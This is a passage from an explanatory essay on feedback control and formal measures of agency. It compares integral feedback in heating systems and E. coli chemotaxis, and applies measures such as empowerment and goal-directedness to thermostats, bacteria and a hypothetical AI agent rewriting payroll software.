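The heating increases while the room is too cold and decreases while it is too warm. The heating stops changing only when *y* = *r*, so the system can settle only at 20 degrees, whatever the constant *d* is. The heating settles at 20 without sunshine and at 15 when *d* = 5. Nobody has to measure the sunshine or calculate how much heating it replaces. In this simple room, the temperature settles for any positive *k*, although with *k* = 4 it overshoots a few times first.

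| Heating | Room settles at, *d* = 0 | Room settles at, *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Proportional, *k* = 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Proportional, *k* = 99 | 19.8 | 19.85 |
| Integral, any positive *k* | 20 | 20 |

The heating at any moment depends on the sum of all past errors. *Integral Control* notes that engineers therefore often describe integral control as the controller's memory.

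The result is exact only if the disturbance is constant. If the sunshine keeps getting stronger by an amount *c* in each unit of time, the heating has to keep falling at the same rate, which it does only if the room stays slightly too warm. The temperature settles at *r* + *c*/*k*. With *c* = 2 and *k* = 4, the room stays at 20.5 degrees for as long as the sunshine keeps strengthening. *E. coli* depends on this kind of error, which a heating engineer would regard as a defect.

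### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* is too small to measure a difference in chemical concentration between its two ends, so it has to track how the concentration changes as it swims. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of Biocircuits' online course, explains the process in detail.

When its flagella turn counter-clockwise, the cell swims forward for about a second, in what biologists call a run. Now and then some of the motors switch to clockwise, the flagella separate, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, random direction. The cell can't choose that direction, but it can change how soon it tumbles again. When the concentration of an attractant such as food is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs toward the attractant last longer and the cell drifts toward it on average. This way of moving along chemical gradients is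 called chemotaxis.

The signal travels quickly from receptors on the cell's surface to the motors. The receptors form complexes with an enzyme called CheA. An active complex attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which acts on the motors and causes tumbling. When attractant binds to a receptor, the complex becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

A slower process keeps the cell able to respond. Without it, a cell in a region with plenty of attractant would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise in concentration could make little difference. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and each tag makes a complex more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, and does so faster when CheA is active. When attractant reduces the activity of the complexes, CheB slows down, methyl groups accumulate, and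 the activity recovers over several minutes. The cell then tumbles as often as it did before, even though the attractant is still there. This recovery, called adaptation, lets *E. coli* detect gradients against background concentrations that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

The activity of the receptor complexes corresponds to the temperature in the heated room, the attractant to the disturbance, and the number of methyl groups to the heating. The methyl groups also serve as a memory. Their number changes slowly, so it still reflects the attractant concentration from shortly before when the receptors are already responding to the present one.

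A cell swimming steadily up a gradient is like the room with strengthening sunshine, except that attractant lowers the activity, whereas sunshine raises the temperature. The activity stays below its target for as long as the concentration keeps rising. This lasting error, which would be a fault in a heating system, makes the cell tumble less and so helps it reach its food.

### Why the adaptation is exact

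The reason methylation restores some of the lost activity is easy to see, but why it restores exactly the right amount at every concentration is much harder to explain. Earlier models achieved this by giving the reaction rates very precise values, so a small change in any of them would have made the recovery inexact.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. It relies on two assumptions. CheR works at full capacity, so it adds methyl groups at a constant rate. This is plausible because, as Biocircuits notes, a cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. In the simplest version of the model, the amount of methylated receptor, *M*, changes at the rate

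*dM/dt* = *V*<sub>R</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>*A*/(*K* + *A*)

Here *A* is the activity, *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and *K* reflects how readily CheB binds to active receptors. The concentration of attractant does not appear anywhere in the equation. Methylation stops changing when the activity reaches

*A*\* = *KV*<sub>R</sub>/(*V*<sub>B</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>)

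which depends only on the enzymes. This requires CheB's top speed to be greater than CheR's.

Suppose *K* = 10, *V*<sub>R</sub> = 1 and *V*<sub>B</sub> = 3, so that *A*\* = 5. A dose of attractant lowers the activity to 2. CheB now removes methyl groups at a rate of 3 × 2/12 = 0.5, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Methylation increases, and the activity rises with it until the two rates are equal again at *A* = 5. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, so that *V*<sub>R</sub> = 2, the resting activity rises to 20 and the cell tumbles much more often. But after a dose of attractant, the activity still returns to exactly 20.

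With a little algebra, we can rewrite the equation for methylation as

*dM/dt* = (*V*<sub>B</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>)(*A*\* − *A*)/(*K* + *A*)

This is integral feedback. The gap between target and actual activity sets how fast the stored quantity, methylation, changes, just as the gap in temperature set how fast the heating changed. The multiplier varies, whereas *k* was constant, but it is always positive, so methylation can stop changing only when the gap is zero.

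Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model with several methylation sites, and generated 6,157 versions by randomly changing its reaction rates and enzyme concentrations. When they doubled or halved all of these at once, over 80% of the models stayed within about 15% of perfect adaptation. They could usually change a single rate by several orders of magnitude without much effect on the precision of adaptation. The time a cell took to adapt, about ten minutes in the original model, was far more sensitive to such changes. This fits an older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ a good deal in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, although all of them do adapt.

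Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the mechanism in living cells in 1999. They engineered *E. coli* so that a chemical added to the medium set how much CheR each cell made, then filmed the cells before and after adding enough attractant to saturate the receptors. Biocircuits reproduces their results for nine levels of CheR, from none to nearly six times the normal amount. The amount of CheR strongly affected how often the cells tumbled at rest and how long they took to adapt, but not how precisely they returned to their earlier tumbling rate. The invented cell with twice as much CheR shows the same pattern, whereas a finely tuned circuit should have lost its precision as soon as the amount changed.

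A year later, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) made the connection to engineering by proving that integral feedback is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any system needs some form of integral feedback to adapt perfectly and robustly. According to Xiao and Doyle's *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, systems in a large class have robust perfect adaptation if and only if they have integral feedback.

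This result is unusually helpful for judging whether bacteria and machines share capacities. Similar behaviour is normally weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In this class of systems, however, the behaviour has such strict requirements that only one kind of mechanism can produce it.

The proof by Yi and colleagues is about a model, so it applies to living bacteria only as far as the model describes them accurately. The CheR experiment is a good reason to think the model is accurate in this respect. But real adaptation is presumably not quite perfect. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them.

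### Building an integral controller into a cell

In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) used the mathematics of integral feedback to build a new controller inside living *E. coli* cells. This makes it harder to argue that integral feedback is just a convenient way to describe chemotaxis.

Their design uses two kinds of molecule that disable each other by binding in pairs. The cell makes the first, *Z*<sub>1</sub>, at a constant rate *μ*, and *Z*<sub>1</sub> drives up the quantity to be controlled, *y*. The cell makes the second, *Z*<sub>2</sub>, at the rate *θy*, so more *y* leads to more *Z*<sub>2</sub>. Every pairing removes one molecule of each kind, so pairing leaves the difference between their numbers unchanged. That difference therefore changes at the rate

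*d*(*Z*<sub>1</sub> − *Z*<sub>2</sub>)/*dt* = *μ* − *θy*

and it can stop changing only when *y* = *μ*/*θ*. With *μ* = 40 and *θ* = 2, the target is 20. Anyone who wants a different target can change either rate.

Aoki and colleagues proved that this arrangement is the only basic design that gives integral feedback in any network of reactions inside a cell, even when the reactions are noisy. They then built it from a protein that switches genes on and a second protein that disables the first. To disturb the system, they made the cells produce an enzyme that breaks down one of the controlled proteins. They also used the controller to keep the growth rate of *E. coli* steady.

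A living cell cannot integrate perfectly, because it grows. Growth dilutes both molecules, which adds a term −*δ*(*Z*<sub>1</sub> − *Z*<sub>2</sub>) to the equation, where *δ* is the rate of dilution. The memory slowly leaks away, and a small error remains unless *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> are equal. The error is smaller when dilution is slow compared with the reactions. Electronic integrators also leak, though usually much less, so in this respect cells and circuits differ in degree.

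### Limits on any controller

Organisms and machines also face the same limits. Suppose the heater in the room can supply at most 15 units. To hold the room at 20 degrees, the heater has to supply 20 − *d* units, so sunshine has to supply at least 5. On a dark day the room cannot get above 15 degrees, however good the controller is.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a general limit of this sort, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose gusts push a boat off course by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 metres, and its engine has three settings, which push it back by 0, 2 or 4 metres. To end up in as few different positions as possible, the pilot uses the first setting for the two weakest gusts, the second for the next two and the third for the two strongest. The boat then always ends up 1 or 2 metres off course. Six disturbances and three responses leave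 at least 6/3 = 2 outcomes, however skilled the pilot is. With six suitable settings, the pilot could bring the boat to the same place every time.

If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A harbour wall that stopped all the gusts would break this assumption, and the boat would stay put without a pilot. Insulation similarly reduces the effect of disturbances on a room, as a thick shell does for an animal.

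Requisite variety is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a pilot with six settings may still choose the wrong one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats it as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sub-goals that fit the main goal. The paper also counts more than the strength of a response as variety, such as how often the system can intervene. This matters for *E. coli*, which at any moment can only keep running or tumble. But ten such choices in a row can go in 1,024 different ways, and the cell gets most of its control from their timing.

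A better-known limit comes from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its title suggests that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If so, a bacterium and a torpedo would both have something like knowledge.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the word "model" suggests. They consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. This is all that "model" means in the theorem, so a regulator that gives one fixed response to every state would count as a model if that response were always the best one. Their standard for a good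 regulator is also odd, since a heater that reliably brought the room to 35 degrees would count as perfect even if everyone wanted 20.

Later authors have tried to prove something closer to the title. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth considers a regulator that receives information, stores some of it, and is only later given its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the regulator has to store everything the information implies about the probable state of the system. The stored information is a model in a much fuller sense, but the result applies only to regulators that may have to serve many goals.

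*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result that applies to many more systems. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem does not establish whether a bacterium believes anything in the sense that the standard theory of action requires.

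Control theorists have a more concrete result for integral feedback, called the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham showed in the 1970s that any controller that removes the lasting error from a whole class of disturbances, even when the controlled system's parameters change somewhat, must contain a process that can generate disturbances of that class. To cancel constant disturbances, a controller needs a part that can hold a constant output when the error is zero, such as an integrator. In the heated room, *u* settles at 20 − *d*, so anyone can work out the strength of the sunshine from the heater's setting. Likewise, a biologist could estimate the concentration around an adapted bacterium from the methylation of its receptors. Both systems carry and use information about their surroundings, but the mathematics doesn't require them to understand it.

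### How much a common mechanism settles

The work on chemotaxis undermines any argument that control of this kind needs a particular material. Integral feedback works with both proteins and electronics, and the same mathematics describes both. Biologists can also use engineering theory to make predictions, for example that changing the amount of CheR will change the target but not the system's ability to return to it. This is stronger evidence that bacteria and machines share a capacity for control than the comparisons of outward behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues had to rely on.

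But integral feedback regulates different things in the two cases. A heating controller uses it to hold the temperature of the room, which is what its owner wants. The bacterium uses it to hold the activity of its own receptors, and an adapted cell in a uniform solution has reached that target whether or not there is any food. Finding food takes a second, larger loop, in which the cell moves, the concentration around it changes, and the change affects how soon it tumbles. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that integral feedback keeps the sensor responsive over a wide range of concentrations, but that the role of other features, such as the speed of adaptation, in successful navigation was still unclear. The exactness of *E. coli*'s adaptation is therefore not a measure of how well it controls where it goes.

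Some things that the can-do notion counts as agents do not use integral feedback. A simple household thermostat only switches the heating on and off, so the room temperature drifts up and down around the target. The bacterium's controller is more sophisticated in this respect. An AI agent that rewrites payroll software corrects itself when a test fails, which is feedback in the broad sense, but it usually has no single error to add up over time. Integral feedback is therefore one good way to achieve functional control, but we cannot make it part of the definition.

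Feedback also presupposes a target. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not which of several possible targets becomes active, or whether the system should act at all. An engineer sets the target of a heating controller by turning a dial, and *E. coli*'s enzymes set the target of its receptors. When attractants and repellents pull *E. coli* in different directions, their effects combine in the same pathway and change how often the cell tumbles, so it does not have to decide between them. An AI agent halfway through replacing the payroll system may find that the old program has been underpaying people for years. It can reproduce the error, correct it, or stop and ask, and the size of the remaining gap between the old program and the new one does not determine which it should do.

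## Can control be measured without looking at what a system is made of?

Shepherd's success rates can apply to a system made of anything, since a tester only has to disturb the system and count how often it reaches its target. But the tester has to know the target first, which is hard with a bacterium or an unfamiliar program. Researchers in AI and biology have therefore proposed formal measures based on what a system senses and does. Some require no target, and others estimate how well a supposed target fits the behaviour. All of them apply equally to proteins, circuits and software, but they often give different results for the same system.

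### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry into its own later sensor readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as the capacity of a communication channel in which actions are the messages sent and later sensor readings are the messages received.

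To calculate it, we need a list of possible actions, a number of steps to look ahead, and the probability of each later observation after each action. From these we can work out the mutual information between the actions *A* and the observations *O*:

*I*(*A*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *A*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the observation before we know which action the system took, and *H*(*O* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The mutual information depends on how often the system takes each action, so empowerment is its maximum over all probability distributions of actions.

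A robot on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and it can sense which square it is on. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which then have the same result as staying put, so there are three distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits. If someone bolts the robot to the floor, every action has the same result and its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits.

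Taking the maximum makes a difference in the corner. A robot that chose its five moves equally often would stay where it was three times out of five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, which the robot reaches by choosing moves so that it ends up on each of the three squares equally often. The figures are higher for two moves, with which the robot can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) but only six from the corner (2.58 bits).

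Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the floor is so slippery that half of the robot's moves work normally and the other half take it to one of the five squares at random. In the open, it then reaches the square it chose with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Even if we know which move it chose, 1.77 bits of uncertainty remain about where it ends up, so its empowerment falls to 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits. If it slipped on every move, its empowerment would be zero.

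A poor sensor has a similar effect. If the robot could sense only whether it was touching a wall, it could not detect the effect of a single move in the middle of a large room, so its empowerment there would be zero. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control.

The same calculation applies to very different things, and Salge and colleagues give the examples of money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. They discuss the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, much as people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They do not consider the evidence for this hypothesis conclusive.

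### Influence is not success

Empowerment measures what a system could do, whatever its goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls it "potential influence" and points out that no goal appears in the formula. The way of choosing actions that gives the maximum is used only to score a situation, not to predict behavior. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward.

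A thermostat that can turn the heating on or off, and whose sensor can detect the difference ten minutes later, has two distinguishable outcomes and so an empowerment of 1 bit. If an electrician swaps two wires, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm and goes off when it is too cold, the thermostat no longer holds the room at 20 degrees. But its empowerment is still 1 bit, because the heating can affect the room just as much as before.

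Very large values can be just as uninformative. An AI agent that can save a 100-character note and read it back, using an alphabet of 64 characters, has an empowerment of at least 100 × log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 600 bits. An agent that could rewrite a payroll system and one that could only fill files with meaningless text would both have at least 600 bits.

Other researchers measure how much information actually flows between a system and its environment, rather than the maximum that could. In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) analysed over 5,000 hours of tracks from *E. coli*, over 600 hours from worms and over 13 hours from flies, and also studied simulated learning programs. They simplified each track to two sensory states, such as moving up or down a gradient, and two kinds of behaviour, such as running and tumbling. They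 estimated how much the current sensory state reduced uncertainty about the next action, and how much the current action reduced uncertainty about the next sensory state.

In *E. coli*, these flows were only around 0.01 bits per second. A formula that combined the two flows predicted how well both the theoretical models and the living organisms navigated, though it was most accurate for the models. This is good evidence that a single measure of sensing and acting can be useful for both organisms and programs. But in a model where conditions changed slowly, navigation was best with an intermediate amount of influence on later sensing.

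Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, found a similar peak when they simulated *E. coli* and varied how strongly its tumbling responded to its internal signal. Navigation improved until the signal carried about 4 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) back to the cell's later input, and then got worse. Cells that respond too strongly also respond to noise in their own sensing, the same fault that made the drone program Brisk wobble in calm air. The figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, because Das and ten Wolde define the flow from action back to sensing differently.

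### The influence of the environment on the agent

Empowerment measures only how much a system's actions can influence its observations. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define a matching measure of how much a system's observations influence its actions. They call it plasticity, a different sense of the word from the ability to reach one goal from different starting points. For each action in a series, they calculate how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about that action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal, and then add up the results. A program that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

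Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity, in their sense, equals the empowerment of its environment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof relies on the fact that in their formalism the agent and the environment both receive and send signals, so we can swap the labels. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. When Bob has more chips, he can make more bets, so Alice has more to respond to.

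They also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period has an upper limit, so when one is near the limit, the other must be low. The limit depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse gets as much new information as possible but has no influence. In the room at the other end, the lever completely determines the light, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that it could not have worked out from its own actions. An agent can still alternate between periods of learning and periods of influence.

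Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on which version of empowerment we use. If we consider everything its switch could do, its empowerment is above zero. But the theorem about mirrored quantities uses a version defined for one particular agent in one particular environment. In that version, a thermostat that follows its rule exactly has zero empowerment, because its past readings already determine whether the heating is on, so its actions add no information about the next reading.

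Under this second version, a faulty switch that sometimes flickered at random would give the thermostat some empowerment even though it made the room's temperature less steady, so a value above zero is not a reliable sign of control. *E. coli* qualifies under either version, partly because its tumbling is random.

### Would the system change its policy?

Under the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent is roughly a system that would switch to a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

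They illustrate the test with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters then lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that discovers this over repeated trials and starts to choose left has adapted its policy.

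The experimenters must change a rule, such as where the cheese usually is, and give the system a chance to learn of the change. They then record which other rules change in response. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm that uses a full set of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions aim at. It produces a diagram of the system's agents and their goals, not a score.

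They apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater now cools the room. The thermostat already on the wall does not adapt, so they do not count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that training produces. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour.)

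The thermostat fails this test. It copes with an open window, but an open window changes the temperature without changing what the heater does. A controller that uses integral feedback can also cope with some changes to the heater. If the heater lost half its strength, the controller would keep increasing its signal until the room was back at 20 degrees. But if the heater began to cool the room instead of warming it, the same controller would make a cold room colder.

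*E. coli* seems to fail a comparable test. The cells in Chen and colleagues' recordings swam up a gradient of methyl-aspartate, an attractant that they cannot use as food. The cell follows the attractant even when doing so no longer leads to nourishment. Natural selection could change the cell's policy over many generations, much as a designer could change the thermostat's.

For an AI agent, the result depends on what we count as one trial. Suppose the command that used to run the payroll tests now only lists them. The agent notices the unexpected output and finds another command that works. If each command is a trial, the agent has adapted. If each trial is a whole job, and the agent starts the next job with the same model and no notes, it will repeat the mistake, so it has not adapted. This problem doesn't arise for the mouse, because Kenton and colleagues assume that it learns only from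 earlier trials.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition. They say that a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

- It can generate actions toward an objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relation changes, it can adapt its behaviour so that it does at least as well as before.

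Functional agency comes in degrees, and Miehling and colleagues rate several systems on each condition. A thermostat reacts to temperature but has no model of outcomes and does not adapt, so they exclude it. A self-driving car models how steering and braking affect its position and speed. They judge that a language model has only correlations between prompts and responses, but they accept that it adapts through the text of a conversation without its parameters changing. Kenton and colleagues are stricter about fixed policies in general.

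By the same reasoning, *E. coli* would lack functional agency. The thermostat's designer built the link between heating and temperature into its wiring, and evolution built the link between fewer tumbles and more food into the cell's chemistry. Neither system represents its link separately. But these ratings are judgements rather than measurements, because Miehling and colleagues give no procedure for finding out whether a system contains a model of outcomes. This is much harder to observe than whether a room stays warm.

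### Does a goal explain the behaviour?

Two other methods start from Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system's recorded inputs and outputs. On the device hypothesis, the system follows a table of reactions. On the agent hypothesis, it pursues a goal more or less efficiently, with some proportion of mistakes. They calculate how probable the recorded actions are on each hypothesis, averaging over many possible tables or goals. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is then

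*P*(agent) = *M*<sub>g</sub>/(*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

where *M*<sub>g</sub> and *M*<sub>d</sub> are the probabilities of the actions on the agent and device hypotheses.

One experiment compared two hypotheses about a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The device hypothesis was that each move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also came out as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. When it ran in circles, the odds were over 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. Following the walls also came out as device behaviour, although people might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. Random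 movement fitted both hypotheses badly, but the device hypothesis still had a probability of 0.92.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. A full description of how the program AlphaGo reacts would need a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The same reasoning favours the agent hypothesis for a program that rewrites payroll software. *E. coli* is probably a close case like the thermostat, since "tumble less when attractant is increasing" is a very short rule.

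Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, if a system can do only one of two things, any description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system actually did, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score instead of a choice between two hypotheses. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. Calculating it requires a causal model of the situation, the system's policy or a record of its behaviour, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For each achievable level of success, we find the most random policy that reaches it, so that we assume nothing about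 the system except its goal and how well it achieves that goal. We then take whichever of these policies best predicts the actual decisions and subtract the predictive score of random guessing from that policy's predictive score.

In their main example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can tell where it is goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is

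0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and so does any system that cannot affect the outcome. If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior.

A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating also scores 0.69 nats per decision, with the utility function "close to 20 degrees". But the thermostat with swapped wires scores the same. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a policy that reliably does the worst possible thing is as goal-directed as one that reliably does the best. They defend this because neither result is likely to be an accident, and suggest giving worse-than-random policies a negative score if we want to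 tell the two apart. We need that change to measure control, because a thermostat that reliably lets a cold room get colder is not controlling the room's temperature in the sense that matters to the person who set it.

A hypothetical bacterium scores far lower. Suppose it either runs or tumbles in each short interval, and the attractant is increasing in half the intervals and decreasing in the other half. It runs in 92% of intervals when the attractant is increasing and 88% when it is decreasing. If running during an increase is worth as much as tumbling during a decrease, the bacterium makes the better choice in only 52% of intervals, and its score is about 0.0008 nats per interval. If we treat the intervals as separate decisions, the scores add up to 0.8 nats over 1,000 intervals. A long record can therefore provide good evidence of a goal even when that goal hardly affects any single choice.

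### Does the system change its own rules?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can produce it. They sort systems into three classes by how they transform an input *I* into an output *R*, leaving random noise aside:

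| Class | Equation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*)*I*(*t*) | Reacts without memory |
| II | *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] | Has memory but follows a fixed rule |
| III | *R*<sub>t</sub> = *T*<sub>t</sub>[*I*<sub>t</sub>], *T*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>t</sub>, *R*<sub>t</sub>) | Changes its rule in response to its own output |

Only a Class III system can be an agent, on their view, but being in Class III is not enough to make it one.

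They simulated one system from each class. The first was a thermostatic switch, whose output jumped immediately whenever the input did. The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. Its output changed more gradually but followed the same pattern in every cycle. The third was a memristor with an extra mechanism, modelled on biological receptors, that adjusted the device's sensitivity and baseline according to its recent activity. Its output pattern drifted from one cycle to the next. When the input changed sign, the switch's output changed at once, the ideal memristor's changed after a small, constant delay, and the adaptive memristor's changed after a delay that kept growing.

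The simulations clearly separate these three systems but are less informative about ordinary thermostats. The simulated switch turned on and off at regular intervals whatever the input, so it had no feedback from the temperature. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control.

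The boundary between Classes II and III is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed equation. But the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline also change according to fixed equations, so we could treat both as part of its memory and put the device in Class II as well. We have the same choice with *E. coli*, because we can describe its methyl groups either as a memory or as a change in how its receptors respond. We also have it with an AI agent whose earlier output stays in its working text and affects what it does next. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, but their own classification seems to depend on how we choose to describe a system.

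### Where the measures disagree

The table applies each measure to the three running examples. A dagger (†) marks a result from applying a published definition to a new case. The other results come from the papers.

| Measure | Thermostat | *E. coli* | AI agent rewriting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit per on/off choice† | Above 0, at most 1 bit per run-or-tumble choice† | Hundreds of bits or more† |
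| Empowerment and Abel and colleagues' plasticity both above zero | Yes for what its switch could do, no for its fixed rule† | Yes† | Yes, if its choices are partly random† |
| Adaptation test | Fails alone, passes with its creation process | A single cell probably fails† | Depends on what counts as a trial† |
| Agent or device | On the knife edge | Probably a close case† | Agent† |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Maximum, if it always chooses correctly† | Very low per choice† | Depends on the goal and its success† |
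| Functional agency | No | No† | Yes† |
| Information-processing class | I or II | II or III† | II or III† |

The measures differ most on the thermostat, which gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness but fails the adaptation test and lacks functional agency. These results are compatible because the goal-directedness score describes how well a goal predicts the thermostat's choices while the heater works normally, whereas the adaptation test concerns what would happen if the heater worked differently. The ranking of *E. coli* and the thermostat also depends on the measure, since the thermostat makes far more reliable choices but the bacterium has a richer memory.

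Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* argues that we should expect this sort of result. It describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. One system may have more agency than another on some dimensions and less on others, so it may not make sense to ask which has more overall. Even bacteria have a minimal kind of goal-directedness on this account, because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

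For the can-do notion of agency, the adaptation test is most useful for choosing test conditions. A tester who measures success rates can include conditions in which the system's actions have new effects. A thermostat might hold the temperature in 95 out of 100 trials with open windows and cold nights, but in none of 100 trials with a heater that cools. An AI agent might succeed less often than the thermostat when its tools work normally, but still finish many of its jobs after someone changes the tools. As with the two drones, reporting these scores separately is more informative than averaging them.

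## How much can today's AI systems and robots control?

AI developers and outside testers now publish success rates for AI agents. We can read these rates as measurements of control if we know the task, the circumstances, the standard of success and how much people helped. Most of the figures are for software tasks, where a computer can often check the result.

### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

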